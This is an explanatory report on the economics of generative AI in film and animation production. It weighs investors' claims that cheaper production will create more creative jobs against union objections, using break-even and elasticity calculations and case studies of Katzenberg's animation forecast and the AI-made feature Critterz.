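# Generative AI in Hollywood production: the investors' case, the unions' objections and the evidence

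## The claim that cheaper production will mean more creative work

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, video or sound from instructions. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over its use. Three years later, it has some use in most stages of film and television production. The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*, from August 2026, describes its growing role from script development to editing, at studios that often prefer not to discuss it.

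Investors in generative AI, and many of the executives who buy it, say it will make films cheaper to produce, so companies will make more films and employ more people in creative jobs. Writers, actors and animators reply that the savings come from cutting their jobs, and that AI companies trained the software on their past work. The two sides could agree on the cost of a single film and still disagree about the total amount of work, which also depends on how many films companies make once each one costs less.

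### How a film is made and where the money goes

In development, writers produce a script and producers look for money. In pre-production, a growing crew casts the film and plans the shoot. Filming, also called physical production, follows. In post-production, editors assemble the footage, and other specialists add sound, music and visual effects. Visual effects are images that artists make or alter after filming and combine with the footage. An animated film has no shoot, so artists produce every frame.

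Studios seldom publish budgets. *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, by the film researcher Follows, combines 107 budgets obtained from leaks and industry contacts, for films ranging from micro-budget productions to the largest studio releases. The writers, producers, director and top few actors (the "above the line" costs) account for 16% to 26% of a budget. Everyone and everything else involved in filming accounts for 56% to 74%, with the highest shares on the biggest films. Post-production takes 7% to 13%, and insurance, accounting, financing and similar costs make up the rest.

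*How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, a late-2025 article by the consultancy McKinsey, gives a rather different split, with pre-production and post-production together making up about half of production spending. The figures probably differ because Follows sorts costs by accounting heading, and a budget lists set construction under production even when carpenters finish the set before anyone films on it. The difference matters because the tools currently work best in planning and post-production.

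Labour's share of the cost matters even more. The California Film Commission reports that the 170 projects in its tax credit programme for the year to June 2026 represent $6.6 billion of direct spending in the state, of which $2.58 billion, or 39%, is "qualified" wages. These include only pay that counts towards the credit, so labour's true share is probably higher, and one half is a reasonable round estimate.

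### What the tools do at each stage

The two sorts of generative AI that matter most in production are language models, which produce text, and video models, such as OpenAI's Sora and Runway's models, which produce moving images. Albergotti (2026), in *Hollywood shouldn’t fear AI*, explains how generated effects differ from conventional ones. In conventional computer graphics, every scene and object takes a great deal of labour and processing power, and a director may wait weeks to see the result. With a generative model, most of the computing happens once, during training on vast amounts of real footage. The model then makes a scene look realistic by predicting what such footage would look like, without calculating the physics. Each further shot is therefore cheap to produce, though its physics can be wrong.

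In development and pre-production, software breaks a script down into lists of locations, props and shots. Image and video models turn a written idea into a storyboard or a moving sketch that a producer can bring to a pitch. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, a January 2026 report that draws on interviews with more than 20 media leaders, found that AI use is most developed at these stages, where the technical demands and the risks are lowest. Martin Scorsese has backed an image-generation start-up and used its product to storyboard a new film, according to Duke University.

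Filming has changed less so far. Jon Erwin, a director and producer, set up a joint venture with the video-model company Luma in April 2026. The Standard's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* describes their process, in which actors perform without a green screen or motion-capture suits and the crew sees them in an AI-generated setting minutes later, in time to shoot another take. The first feature to use it, *Young Washington*, had grossed more than $40 million by July, double its production budget.

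In post-production, the tools dub dialogue into other languages, make actors look younger, extend shots and erase stray microphones from the frame. This work is slow by hand. Studio executives told McKinsey in 2025 that they expected "efficiency gains" of as much as 80% to 90% in visual effects and 3D modelling. The upper figure could mean 90% less labour per shot, which would let one artist do the work of ten, or 90% more output per hour, which would let one artist do the work of almost two.

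Both figures were expectations. In their own trials, the leaders in the January report had found potential for productivity increases of 5% to 10%, and only in particular uses. McKinsey estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of US spending on original content within five years. Halving the cost of that fifth would reduce total spending by about 10%.

### Who the parties are

Production companies make films and programmes. Studios and streaming services pay for and distribute them, and often own production companies as well. Seven buyers account for 84% of US content spending, according to McKinsey. The AI vendors include specialists such as Runway, Luma and Stability AI alongside much larger companies such as Google and OpenAI. Some vendors also invest in studios, and vice versa. In June 2026, Google put about $75 million into the independent studio A24, and the studio Lionsgate took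 a stake in Runway.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers, the Directors Guild of America represents directors, and IATSE represents most film crews. They bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which acts for the studios and streaming services. None of the four unions asks for a ban on AI. They hold that it should assist their members, not replace them, and the WGA and SAG-AFTRA have written limits on its use into their contracts. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) describes a proposal from actors for financial penalties that would cancel whatever a producer saved by using an AI-generated performer. Producers could still use the technology, but they would no longer save on wages by doing so.

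### The investors' argument

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The tools cut the cost of making a film.
2. At the lower cost, projects that nobody would have paid for become worth funding.
3. More projects hire more people, even if each project hires fewer.
4. People without money or connections can make films of professional quality, and some of them build careers on it.

Erwin told The Economist that Hollywood has "unsustainable economics", in which huge costs push studios towards safe choices such as endless sequels. A studio that stands to lose less on each film can afford to take on unfamiliar projects. Erwin's career also supports the point about newcomers, since he started out in the 1990s with a $3,000 digital camera when a 35mm film camera cost $300,000. He is now in business with an AI vendor, so he has a commercial interest in promoting the technology.

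The producer Michael Shamberg goes further in a guest column for TheWrap, *Hollywood Needs AI*. He writes that the next generation of Hollywood directors are "kids at home on laptops", and that AI creators can spend ten dollars to produce scenes like the folding city in *Inception*, a 90-second sequence that cost millions. The comparison is too favourable to AI, because the millions paid for designing a new image and finishing it to cinema standard, while the ten dollars pays for generating something like it afterwards. Still, such a sequence would be very cheap even at a thousand times Shamberg's figure, or $10,000.

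A cheap film also has to find viewers. McKinsey's interviewees expected established brands to gain from a flood of new material, because people recognise them, and the large companies keep their advantage in distribution. McKinsey rates the spread of professional-grade production to small studios and individuals as less certain than changes to existing workflows.

#### James Cameron

James Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, has made the most specific version of the promise about jobs. On a podcast in 2025, he said that big, effects-heavy films would keep getting made only if the industry found a way to "cut the cost of that in half", as Gizmodo quoted him. TheWrap's *James Cameron Reveals What Makes Him Hopeful Yet ‘Queasy’ About AI* reports that he immediately added that he did not mean laying off half the staff of an effects company, but "doubling their speed to completion on a given shot",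 so that artists finish sooner and go on to other work.

Cameron would gain in several ways if AI made production cheaper. His films are among the most expensive ever made, and *Avatar: The Way of Water* had a reported budget of $460 million. In September 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, which sells generative AI tools to the entertainment industry (Stability AI, 2024), and a later funding announcement lists him among its individual investors (Stability AI, 2026). The podcast's host was Meta's chief technology officer, and Cameron's company Lightstorm Vision had just signed a partnership with Meta (Meta, *Boz to the Future Episode 23*). Lightstorm Vision has since bought Outsyders, an AI-driven 3D company (Chitwood, 2026, *James Cameron's Lightstorm Acquires AI-Driven 3D Tech Company Outsyders*).

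Cameron argues for using the technology to speed up effects work under human artists, but he is not enthusiastic about every use of it. *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him describing its output as "all of human art and human experience put into a blender".

#### Ashton Kutcher

Kutcher, an actor turned venture capitalist, discussed Sora with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt at an event that the Berggruen Institute's *AI Visionaries* page dates to April 16, 2024. He asked why anyone would film an establishing shot of a house when they could create one for $100. Berger (2024), in *Ashton Kutcher sides with the enemy over actor and writer colleagues*, reports that Kutcher also expected people eventually to generate whole films for themselves. After writers and critics attacked the remarks, Kutcher said that AI would change jobs but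 that he did not think it would replace the film industry.

His firm, Sound Ventures, had raised $243 million the year before to invest in AI companies, including OpenAI, and it is also an investor in Stability AI. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026.

Kutcher's forecast does not fit easily with the rest of the investors' case. He predicted "more content than there are eyeballs on the planet to consume it", with each piece worth only as much as the viewing it attracts. If he is right, there will be a great many films but not necessarily much money to pay the people who work on them.

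#### Peter Chernin

Chernin, a veteran media executive, founded the production company North Road in 2022 with $800 million in outside funding, according to Axios' *Peter Chernin forms new content studio with $800 million investment* (2022). In November 2024 he backed Promise, a new studio that uses generative AI to make films and series. According to Promise's launch announcement, Chernin and Andrew Chen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the investment round, and Chernin said that "prioritizing artists and creatives is the only approach". In 2025 North Road put in more money and Google also invested, on undisclosed terms, according to TheWrap's *Promise AI Studio Adds Google, Michael Ovitz as Investors*.

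Chernin therefore owns part of a studio that profits if AI production works, and runs a conventional production company that could use the same methods. He commits Promise to treating artists a certain way, but not to any number of jobs. George Strompolos, Promise's chief executive, makes the newcomers' case more directly. He told McKinsey that online video had opened up distribution and that AI would do the same for "production and creation itself".

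### How many more films it would take

Suppose that a film needs L person-years of labour and that companies make N films, so total work is N × L. If the tools cut labour per film by a share s, each film needs L × (1 − s), and total work stays level only if the number of films grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), called the break-even output. A 30% cut in labour requires 1.43 times as many films, and a 50% cut requires twice as many. A 90% cut, which the former studio head Jeffrey Katzenberg has forecast for animation, requires ten times as many.

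Cameron's remark fits the formula. If artists finish each shot in half the time, an effects company can keep all its staff busy if its customers order twice as many shots. If they order the same number, half the staff will have nothing to do, regardless of anyone's intentions.

Whether customers would order twice as many depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity buyers want rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, the extra sales offset the lower price and total spending stays the same. If it is above 1, total spending rises when the price falls.

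Take a film on which labour is half the cost, and halve the labour. The cost falls by a quarter, to 0.75 of what it was. Assume that the price falls in step with the cost, and that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price. Output then grows by a factor of 0.75 to the power of −e. For output to double, e must equal ln 2 / ln(1/0.75), or about 2.4. The same calculation for the other two cuts gives the following:

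| Cut in labour per film | Break-even output | Fall in cost per film | Elasticity needed | Total spending needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 15% | 2.2 | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 25% | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45% | 3.9 | 5.5 times |

The last column is break-even output multiplied by the new cost per film. If films become 25% cheaper, buyers must spend 50% more in total before the amount of work returns to its old level. This is because the cut falls entirely on labour while the other half of the budget stays the same, so each dollar of production spending pays for less work.

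These results depend on labour's share of the cost. If that share is 39%, as in the California figures, halving labour requires an elasticity of about 3.2. If it is 60%, the required elasticity is about 1.9. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the AI tools, which would reduce the saving and raise the required elasticity.

The required elasticity would be lower if the tools also saved money on things other than labour. A former studio executive told McKinsey that car chases which once required closing off parts of a city for two months could now be recreated virtually. Some of that money goes on location fees and travel, and cutting those makes a film cheaper without removing anyone's work. If the tools halved every cost in a film, including labour, an elasticity of 1 would be enough, because the same total spending would buy twice as many films and employ as many people as before.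 Cameron would then get both of his wishes, halving the cost and keeping all of the staff. Faster effects work alone cannot achieve this unless effects make up nearly the whole budget.

The weakest assumption is that prices follow costs. A cinema charges much the same for a cheap film as for an expensive one, and a streaming subscriber pays a monthly fee whatever the films cost to make. The demand that matters here comes from the companies that commission films. A few of them do most of the buying, so a producer who cuts costs has to bargain with a customer who can often see the budget. For that reason, McKinsey expects distributors to keep most of the value, as they did when digital cameras replaced film.

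Spending trends also count against the claim. Leaving AI aside, McKinsey projects that US spending on original content will fall by 2% a year, as buyers turn to sports rights and licensed programmes, and that total viewing time will level off. The longer history in the same report supports the investors, because television, the video recorder and the DVD each led to more production and more viewing. But those inventions gave people new occasions to watch, which cheaper film-making does not do by itself. It might do so if it leads to new kinds of entertainment, as some of McKinsey's interviewees expect.

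### Two uses of a saving

A company that can make its films for less can either make more of them on the same budget or make the same number and spend less. If a studio spends $1 billion a year on ten films, half of it on labour, and then halves the labour cost of each, a film costs $75 million instead of $100 million.

If the studio keeps its total budget the same, it can make about 13 films, and its spending on labour falls from $500 million to $333 million. If it still makes ten films, it spends $750 million, including $250 million on labour, and has $250 million left for profit, debt or other uses.

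The investors' claim that more creative people will find work can hold only if the studio makes more films, because otherwise there are no extra projects to staff. Even then, it holds only in part. A studio that makes 13 films instead of 10 needs 13 directors and 13 scripts, so directors and writers may well gain. But the crews and effects artists whose labour the tools replaced lose more work than the extra films provide, unless the studio also raises its budget. Employment can therefore rise in some occupations while falling overall.

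Studios have good reasons to keep the savings from cheaper production rather than spend them on more films. S&P Global (2026) estimates that Paramount's eight films of 2025 will lose a combined $85.5 million over their lifetimes. Two of them together cost $495.5 million to make. Cutting the cost of those two by a quarter would save about $124 million, enough to turn the combined loss into a profit without making more films.

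Studios may also spend the savings on the same film. "If you reduce the cost of VFX, the movie doesn't get cheaper", a studio executive told McKinsey, because the studio puts the money into making the film look better. This happened with computer graphics, and average blockbuster budgets rose by 30% over two decades. *The Limits of Disruption*, an academic article that compares news coverage from early 2025 with effects workers' accounts in interviews, likewise argues that effects labour persists despite AI. Where studios spend savings this way, artists keep their jobs because directors ask for more elaborate shots. But the film costs as much as before, so no additional project becomes worth funding and the newcomers are no closer to getting in.

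## Jeffrey Katzenberg's forecast of a 90% cut in animation labour

Jeffrey Katzenberg's forecast for animation is among the most extreme any film executive has made about AI, and he knows the business well. As chairman of Walt Disney Studios in the 1980s and early 1990s, he oversaw *The Little Mermaid* and *Beauty and the Beast*. He then co-founded DreamWorks and ran its animation company, which made *Shrek*. He is now a founding partner of WndrCo, an investment firm that backs AI companies.

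### The forecast, the essay and the new studio

In November 2023, in the week that Hollywood's actors ended their strike, Katzenberg spoke on a panel at a Bloomberg conference in Singapore. He said that in "the good old days" a world-class animated film took 500 artists five years, and added, "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now" (*AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*, from the trade news site Cartoon Brew). He also called AI "a new paintbrush or a new camera" and expected it to give artists access to things that had been out of their reach, but he did not say how many more films would be made as a result.

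A year later, at a Fortune conference in December 2024, Katzenberg said that leading showrunners, the writer-producers who run television series, had "almost across the board" told him that AI tools were helpful and even inspiring. *DreamWorks cofounder Jeffrey Katzenberg says top Hollywood writers and showrunners are welcoming* (Del Rey, 2024) contrasts this with the anxiety that writers and actors voiced during the 2023 strikes. Katzenberg was reporting conversations with people in his own network, all at the top of their profession. A showrunner who gets more work done with AI has good reason to like it, but may also need fewer junior writers.

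Katzenberg appeared on stage with May Habib, whose company Writer sells generative AI to businesses and has WndrCo as an investor, and Sujay Jaswa, WndrCo's other founder. Jaswa said the firm was betting that AI would improve industries without destroying them, because it thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) was "a long way away". If that was wrong, he said, "all bets are off".

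Katzenberg returned to animation as a founder in September 2026. Early that month, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that he was planning a start-up that would train its own video models and try to win over filmmakers. The founders were already talking to potential investors.

On September 23, Katzenberg published an essay of almost 2,400 words on X. He wrote that "to resist technology is to risk irrelevance" (Knapp, 2026, *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance*) and that Hollywood was wasting energy trying to make AI disappear when it could be settling the terms. He wanted those terms to cover consent, credit and pay, according to Lang (2026) in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*. *L’IA va-t-elle détruire Hollywood ?* (Allard, 2026) summarises his message to technology companies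 as a reminder that Silicon Valley needs creators.

In the essay, he also made his version of the investors' argument, writing that as costs come down, "more films will get made, not fewer", studios will take more risks, and there will be "more seats at the table" (quoted in Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI*, 2026). Two days later, Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, reported his plan for a studio that would use AI to make films and television programmes. In that interview he promised outright that "there will be more jobs". The studio and the start-up are probably one venture, since The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* later described the start-up as an AI film company.

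Katzenberg stands to gain in several ways. Besides Writer, WndrCo has backed Cartwheel, which develops AI tools for animating 3D characters, and Reactor, which works on real-time AI video. These companies do better if studios buy software that saves animators' labour, and better still if artists stop opposing it. His new company also gives him a stake in the terms he wants artists to negotiate, because training a video model takes a great deal of footage and he will be among those paying if artists win the right to payment for theirs.

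### What a tenth of the labour would mean

People interpreted the 2023 forecast differently. Cartoon Brew's headline applied the 90% cut to both labour and production time. TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* recast it as a forecast about costs. The illustrator James Gurney took it to mean 90% fewer artists.

Five hundred artists working for five years put in 2,500 person-years. The table shows how each version of the cut changes that total.

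| Version | Artists | Years | Person-years | Cut in labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzenberg's "good old days" | 500 | 5 | 2,500 | none |
| A tenth of the artists, same schedule | 50 | 5 | 250 | 90% |
| Same artists, a tenth of the schedule | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 90% |
| A tenth of both | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 99% |

Katzenberg most likely meant a 90% cut in total labour, which leaves 250 person-years per film or somewhat less. To keep the same number of jobs, studios would have to make ten times as many films at 250 person-years each, or a hundred times as many at 25.

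Cutting animation labour by 90% would reduce a film's budget by less than 90%, because artists' pay is only part of it. If artists account for half the budget, a $100 million film would still cost $55 million. If they account for 70%, which is more plausible in animation because there are no sets or locations to pay for, it would cost $37 million. Even if the artists cost nothing, the studio would still spend $30 million on the voice cast, the director, the music, the computing and everything else. To bring the total down to $10 million, it would have to cut those other costs by 90% too.

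The baseline is also too high. *The Lion King*, which Disney made during Katzenberg's time there, had a reported budget of $45 million. Even if all of that had gone to artists, 2,500 person-years of work would have paid only $18,000 a year each, and Disney's artists earned much more than that. Probably the 500 artists did not all work for the full five years. A small group develops the story and designs for much of that time, and most of the crew joins later. If the real figure was nearer 1,000 person-years, a 90% cut would leave 100 rather than 250, which would make the forecast harder to meet.

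### Whether any film has met the forecast

The three years ran out in November 2026. Studios do not usually publish staffing records, but a budget puts a ceiling on the labour that a film can have used. Assume that an artist costs $100,000 a year, including benefits, and pretend that the entire budget went on artists:

| Film (2024) | Reported budget | Most person-years it could buy |
|---|---|---|
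| *Inside Out 2* (Pixar) | $200 million | 2,000 |
| *The Wild Robot* (DreamWorks) | $78 million | 780 |
| *Flow* (Latvia, France and Belgium) | $3.7 million | 37 |

The true figures for the two American films must be lower, because much of the spending on both went on things other than artists. *The Wild Robot* therefore used less than a third of the labour in Katzenberg's baseline, before generative AI could have contributed much. Some of the saving he expected from AI had already happened by other means, or was never possible.

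*Flow*, a film without dialogue about a cat in a flood, was directed by Gints Zilbalodis and animated by a small team in Blender, a free 3D program, without generative AI. Wages are lower in Latvia than in California, but even at $50,000 a year the budget would pay for only 74 person-years, well below Katzenberg's 250. In 2025 *Flow* won the Academy Award for best animated feature, beating both of the other films in the table. If "world-class" means good enough to win an Oscar, *Flow* met the labour target two years early, without the technology that was supposed to make it possible. But it took about five and a half years to make, so it did not meet the target for time.

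Katzenberg presumably meant a film with the detail and finish of a Pixar or DreamWorks release. No studio has shown that it made one with 250 person-years of work. *Critterz*, an animated feature planned around OpenAI's video model, is the best-known attempt to get close. Even Katzenberg, who had more reason than anyone to point to a success, opened his September 2026 essay with a single scene of AI animation, fully lit and well composed, that a technology founder had shown him. It reminded him of seeing *Luxo Jr.* for the first time.

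That comparison is less flattering than it sounds, because *Luxo Jr.* was a two-minute short that Pixar made in 1986, nine years before its first feature, *Toy Story*. AI is moving much faster than computer graphics did, so the gap could be far shorter this time. Still, by Katzenberg's own account, he had seen only an impressive scene two months before his deadline.

On a more generous reading, Katzenberg may have meant that a film *started* in late 2026 would need a tenth of the labour. Films already in cinemas would then be weak evidence, since their makers did most of the work with older tools. A crew of 500 working for a tenth of the usual time could test the claim by mid-2027, but a crew of 50 on the old schedule would not finish until 2031. Lang wrote in September that "We'll find out if he was right in… 2026", which on this reading is a little too early. The forecast could still come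 true late, but it was wrong about what studios would be doing by November 2026.

### Why artists doubted it

Gurney, who wrote and illustrated the *Dinotopia* books and once painted backgrounds for an animated feature, responded to Katzenberg within days. Gurney Journey's *Will AI Eliminate 90% Of Animation Studio Jobs?* (2023) gives four reasons why the forecast was wrong. Three years later, some have held up better than others.

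His best point is that when anyone in a company can produce another version of a scene at the press of a button, it becomes hard to settle on one. Katzenberg's own essay supports this, describing animators rebuilding one second of film for the tenth time when the ninth "wasn't quite right". Much of the labour in a top animated film goes into versions that audiences never see. If AI cuts the work in each version by 90% and the director still asks for ten versions, total work on that second falls by 90%. With 30 versions it falls by 70%, and with 100 it doesn't fall at all. Nobody knows how many versions a director would want if each took so little work, but the number is unlikely to stay at ten.

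Gurney also argued that AI gives striking results quickly but still needs human skill and effort to reach a standard the public will accept. This is a matter of degree, and the tools have improved a great deal since 2023. His argument is still a reason to be careful with demonstrations, since a good scene is little evidence of how much work it takes to keep characters and sets consistent for 90 minutes.

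He also expected new methods to come from small companies, because large studios cannot easily change their settled ways of working. Katzenberg's later plan for a new studio fits this. But the expectation is about who will use the tools first, and it gives no reason to think that labour will not fall. A small studio that makes good films with 50 people would put pressure on the large ones to do the same.

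Gurney's argument about lawyers has held up worst. He thought fear of copyright claims would keep AI out of the big studios, but generative AI now has some use at most stages of production. One of his readers anticipated this, replying that nothing stops a studio from using AI to create new material from characters and designs it already owns. Another argued that a studio cannot copyright purely AI-generated art and would not make a film it could not control. The US Copyright Office does protect the parts of a work that a human created, so the rule gives studios a reason to keep some artists on a film, but not 500.

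### Cinema musicians and hand-drawn animators

Katzenberg offers two historical examples to artists who fear for their jobs. Both are better evidence of the art form's growth than of what happens to the people who work in it.

The older example is the arrival of recorded sound in the late 1920s. Musicians who accompanied silent films in cinemas feared that it would put them out of work. Katzenberg, quoted by Lang, writes, "They were right. Those pit jobs did not come back." He argues that, in return, sound gave cinema the musical, the modern score, sound design and audio engineering.

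The American Federation of Musicians, the union many of them belonged to, puts the loss at 22,000 theatre jobs, against a few hundred new ones playing on soundtracks. Sound also created work for engineers, composers and writers of dialogue, so counting only musicians makes the effect on total employment look worse than it was. But most of the people who lost work did not get the new jobs. A violinist in a Cleveland cinema was unlikely to become a sound engineer in Los Angeles.

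The economics of sound also differed from those of generative AI. Sound gave audiences something new, and they paid to hear it. It made films more expensive to produce, and the jobs it destroyed were in cinemas, where one recording could replace many orchestras. Generative AI is supposed to make production cheaper by cutting labour, and viewers may not notice any difference. The history of sound gives no reason to expect that they would watch ten times as much animation as a result.

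The move from hand-drawn to computer animation is the closer parallel, and Katzenberg was in charge for part of it. Speaking in New York in June 2025, he recalled that films such as *The Lion King* needed as many as 135,000 hand-drawn cels, and that the people most frightened of computer animation were those it would disrupt. He said that animation had since grown bigger than ever and that "there have never been more jobs", though they were different ones (Kirsner, 2025, *Hollywood Veteran Katzenberg on AI*).

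The history of crew sizes supports Katzenberg's forecast better than the evidence he seems to have used. Pixar made *Toy Story* with a staff of about 110 and a budget of about $30 million. *The Lion King*, a year earlier, had taken about 800 people and $45 million. Computer animation therefore began with a cut in staff close to the one he forecasts for AI. Crews then grew, because directors asked for more once they had the new tools, and because convincing hair, water, cloth and crowds each needed specialists. *Spider-Man: Across the Spider-Verse* (2023) had around 1,000 artists.

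Whether this happens again depends on where the extra work comes from. With conventional software, a more detailed image takes more people to build and adjust the detail. A generative model fills in much of the detail itself. Directors will surely ask for more than they do now, but meeting those requests may not take hundreds more artists.

Even in the good case, many individuals lost out. DreamWorks stopped making hand-drawn features after *Sinbad* lost a great deal of money in 2003, and Katzenberg acknowledges in his essay that the change displaced artists. A reader of Gurney Journey who knew animators at the time recalled that DreamWorks tried to retrain them, though he warned that most of his knowledge was second-hand. By his account, designers moved across fairly smoothly and new technical jobs opened up. He said many senior animators tried computer animation for a while and then retired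 or changed field, because the work felt more like slow puppetry than drawing.

Katzenberg told the New York audience that those who learned to use the computer "thrived and prospered". That may be true, but it leaves out those who could not or did not want to learn.

His claim about the number of jobs was also badly timed, and he gave no figure for it. Pixar had cut about 175 jobs, or 14% of its staff, the year before, and Technicolor, one of the world's largest effects and animation groups, had collapsed in February 2025. AI was not the main cause of either. Animation employs far more people worldwide than it did in 1995, but employment at the large American and European companies had recently been falling.

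### How the savings would become jobs

Lang mainly complains that in the 2026 essay Katzenberg repeats his forecast and promises more films, but explains little about how the gains would create work for the artists who lose theirs. When an artist Katzenberg had known for decades asked him whether AI video meant the end of their profession, he told her "Certainly not". That answer is compatible with the 90% forecast, because the profession would survive even if only one animator in ten kept a job.

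Keeping all ten workers employed would require a tenfold rise in output. If the big American studios together release a dozen animated features a year, they would have to release 120, or more than two a week. Families do not go to the cinema that often, and each wide release needs a marketing campaign that can cost tens of millions of dollars, however few people made the film.

The extra films would mostly have to find their audience elsewhere, on streaming services and online. Katzenberg has a reasonable point there, because a film that costs a tenth as much can survive on a much smaller audience. Series, shorts and new formats could also absorb some of the labour, and he expects "entirely new forms of storytelling". He tried to create one with Quibi, a service for short, expensively made programmes to watch on a phone, which raised $1.75 billion and closed in 2020 after seven months. The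 money paid for many new shows and the people who made them, but only until it became clear that there were too few viewers.

Other executives do not appear to have settled the question either. *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference* (Lang, 2026) reports that in October 2026, studio heads at the View Conference, an animation and effects event, discussed whether and how they could protect their workforces.

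### The Animation Guild's contract

Katzenberg tells artists to fight for terms, which animators in Los Angeles had already tried to do. The Animation Guild, a branch of IATSE, represents several thousand artists, writers and technicians at the big studios there. It helped commission a survey of executives about which jobs AI would affect, then sought protection in its 2024 negotiations with the AMPTP against studios replacing its members with AI or forcing them to use it.

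The guild won considerably less than it sought. Under the contract, a studio must tell artists when it requires them to use generative AI. Artists can ask to discuss the requirement but have no right to refuse. The contract also sets no minimum crew size and does not prohibit a studio from using AI to do work that an artist would have done. Several members of the guild's negotiating committee publicly opposed the deal, largely over AI, including Mike Rianda, the director of *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*. Members ratified the contract in December 2024 with about 76% in favour.

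Many of the artists were out of work or worried about it, so they were poorly placed to threaten a strike. The contract raised wages by 7% in its first year and by smaller amounts in the next two. But higher pay also increases what a studio saves by employing fewer artists.

The terms Katzenberg recommends would partly help artists. Consent would let them keep their drawings out of training data, and payment would compensate them for past work that the software uses, but neither would give anyone a job on a crew. A studio that shared a tenth of the wages it saved would replace only a tenth of what the displaced artists used to earn. A minimum crew size, which is not among his terms, would protect jobs directly but reduce the studio's savings.

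The guild's contract runs until the end of July 2027. If by then the tools have come close to what Katzenberg predicted, the animators will have a stronger case for such a rule but less bargaining power to get it.

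## Critterz, an animated feature planned around OpenAI's video model

*Critterz* is a family film about small forest creatures. Its producers set out to make it for under $30 million in about nine months, compared with about three years for a conventional animated feature. In September 2025, the British company Vertigo Films and Native Foreign, a production company and advertising agency in Los Angeles, announced that the film was in production. They hoped to premiere it at the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026 and release it in cinemas worldwide later that year. The film was meant to be a public test of OpenAI's tools, including the video model Sora. But OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and *Critterz* missed its planned premiere.

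The project grew out of a five-minute short from 2023. Chad Nelson, now a creative strategist at OpenAI, designed its characters and forest with DALL-E, the company's image generator, and animators animated them with conventional software. The short therefore used AI only for design. The feature also needs a model to generate movement and keep the characters recognisable throughout.

### The method

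The plan combined human work and generated images in roughly this order:

1. Screenwriters write the script. James Lamont and Jon Foster, who worked on *Paddington in Peru*, wrote it, and Tom Butterworth later shared the credit.
2. Artists draw the characters and settings.
3. The team feeds the drawings to OpenAI's tools, which turn them into detailed images.
4. A video model turns the images into moving shots, and the team chooses the best version of each.
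5. Human actors voice the characters, and editors assemble the film.

Much of the labour is in choosing among generated clips. Nik Kleverov, the film's director and a co-founder of Native Foreign, said in a June 2026 Masters of Scale interview, *OpenAI’s Critterz blowback*, that for some shots in a 2024 Toys "R" Us commercial he generated about 1,000 versions before he got one good enough to finish with conventional effects. He now needs five or ten if he starts from a strong still image of the shot. In a feature with 1,500 shots, that would mean 7,500 to 15,000 clips to review, compared with 1.5 million at the old rate. The lower number makes a nine-month schedule at least conceivable, which it would not have been in 2024.

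The drawings are also meant to help secure copyright. Successful family films earn a great deal from toys and other merchandise, but anyone could copy a character that had no copyright protection. Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?* reports that the producers hoped the artists' sketches and the actors' voices would provide some protection. Native Foreign had already registered a US copyright in the short by keeping a record of each human change to the designs, including 20 revisions to a character's eyes. For the feature, Kleverov hired character and world designers to draw everything by hand first.

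### Who paid and how many people worked on it

Vertigo's parent company, Federation Studios in Paris, was to fund the film, according to Entrepreneur's *An AI-Made Animated Feature Film Backed By OpenAI Is Premiering Next Year*. OpenAI's role is less clear. Kleverov spoke of OpenAI "backing" the film and said the production had an exclusive arrangement with it, and Nelson is one of the producers. But after the film missed Cannes, OpenAI said it was "neither the film's financier nor its producer", according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles*. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI contributed tools and publicity but no money. If it also provided computing free or below cost, the budget understates what another producer would have to spend.

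The Wall Street Journal's original report put the team at about 30 people, according to BGR's *OpenAI Sets Its Sights On Hollywood With AI-Animated Movie Critterz*. In May 2026 the producer James Richardson told Bloomberg that such a film would once have taken 300 people three years, or 200 people four years, and that "we're doing it in nine months with 15 people".

| Version | People | Years | Person-years |
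|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional film, larger crew | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Conventional film, smaller crew | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| *Critterz*, September 2025 report | 30 | 0.75 | 22.5 |
| *Critterz*, Richardson in May 2026 | 15 | 0.75 | 11.25 |

If accurate, these figures mean a 97% to 99% cut in labour, well beyond Katzenberg's 90%. But they are hard to reconcile with the budget. Thirty people working for nine months would cost $4.5 million even at $200,000 a year each, which leaves up to $25 million for everything else. Voice actors, writers, music, computing and producers' fees could account for some of that. More likely, the headcounts cover only a core team and leave out contractors, or the producers expect to spend far less than $30 million.

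The gap affects how many more films studios would have to make to keep the same amount of work. If the headcounts are complete, they would have to make between 36 and 80 times as many. If the whole $30 million went on labour at $100,000 per person-year, it would pay for 300 person-years, and about three times as many films would be enough. The true figure is somewhere between, and the producers have not published the payroll needed to calculate it.

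They did promise that artists would "share in the upside" under a new financial model, in an announcement reprinted in The Future of the Force's *Critterz launches a new era of AI native cinema* (2025). They gave no percentage and did not explain how the share would relate to ordinary wages. Any payment from that share would depend on the film making a profit. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so a $30 million film has to sell about $60 million in tickets to recover its production cost from cinemas alone, not counting marketing.

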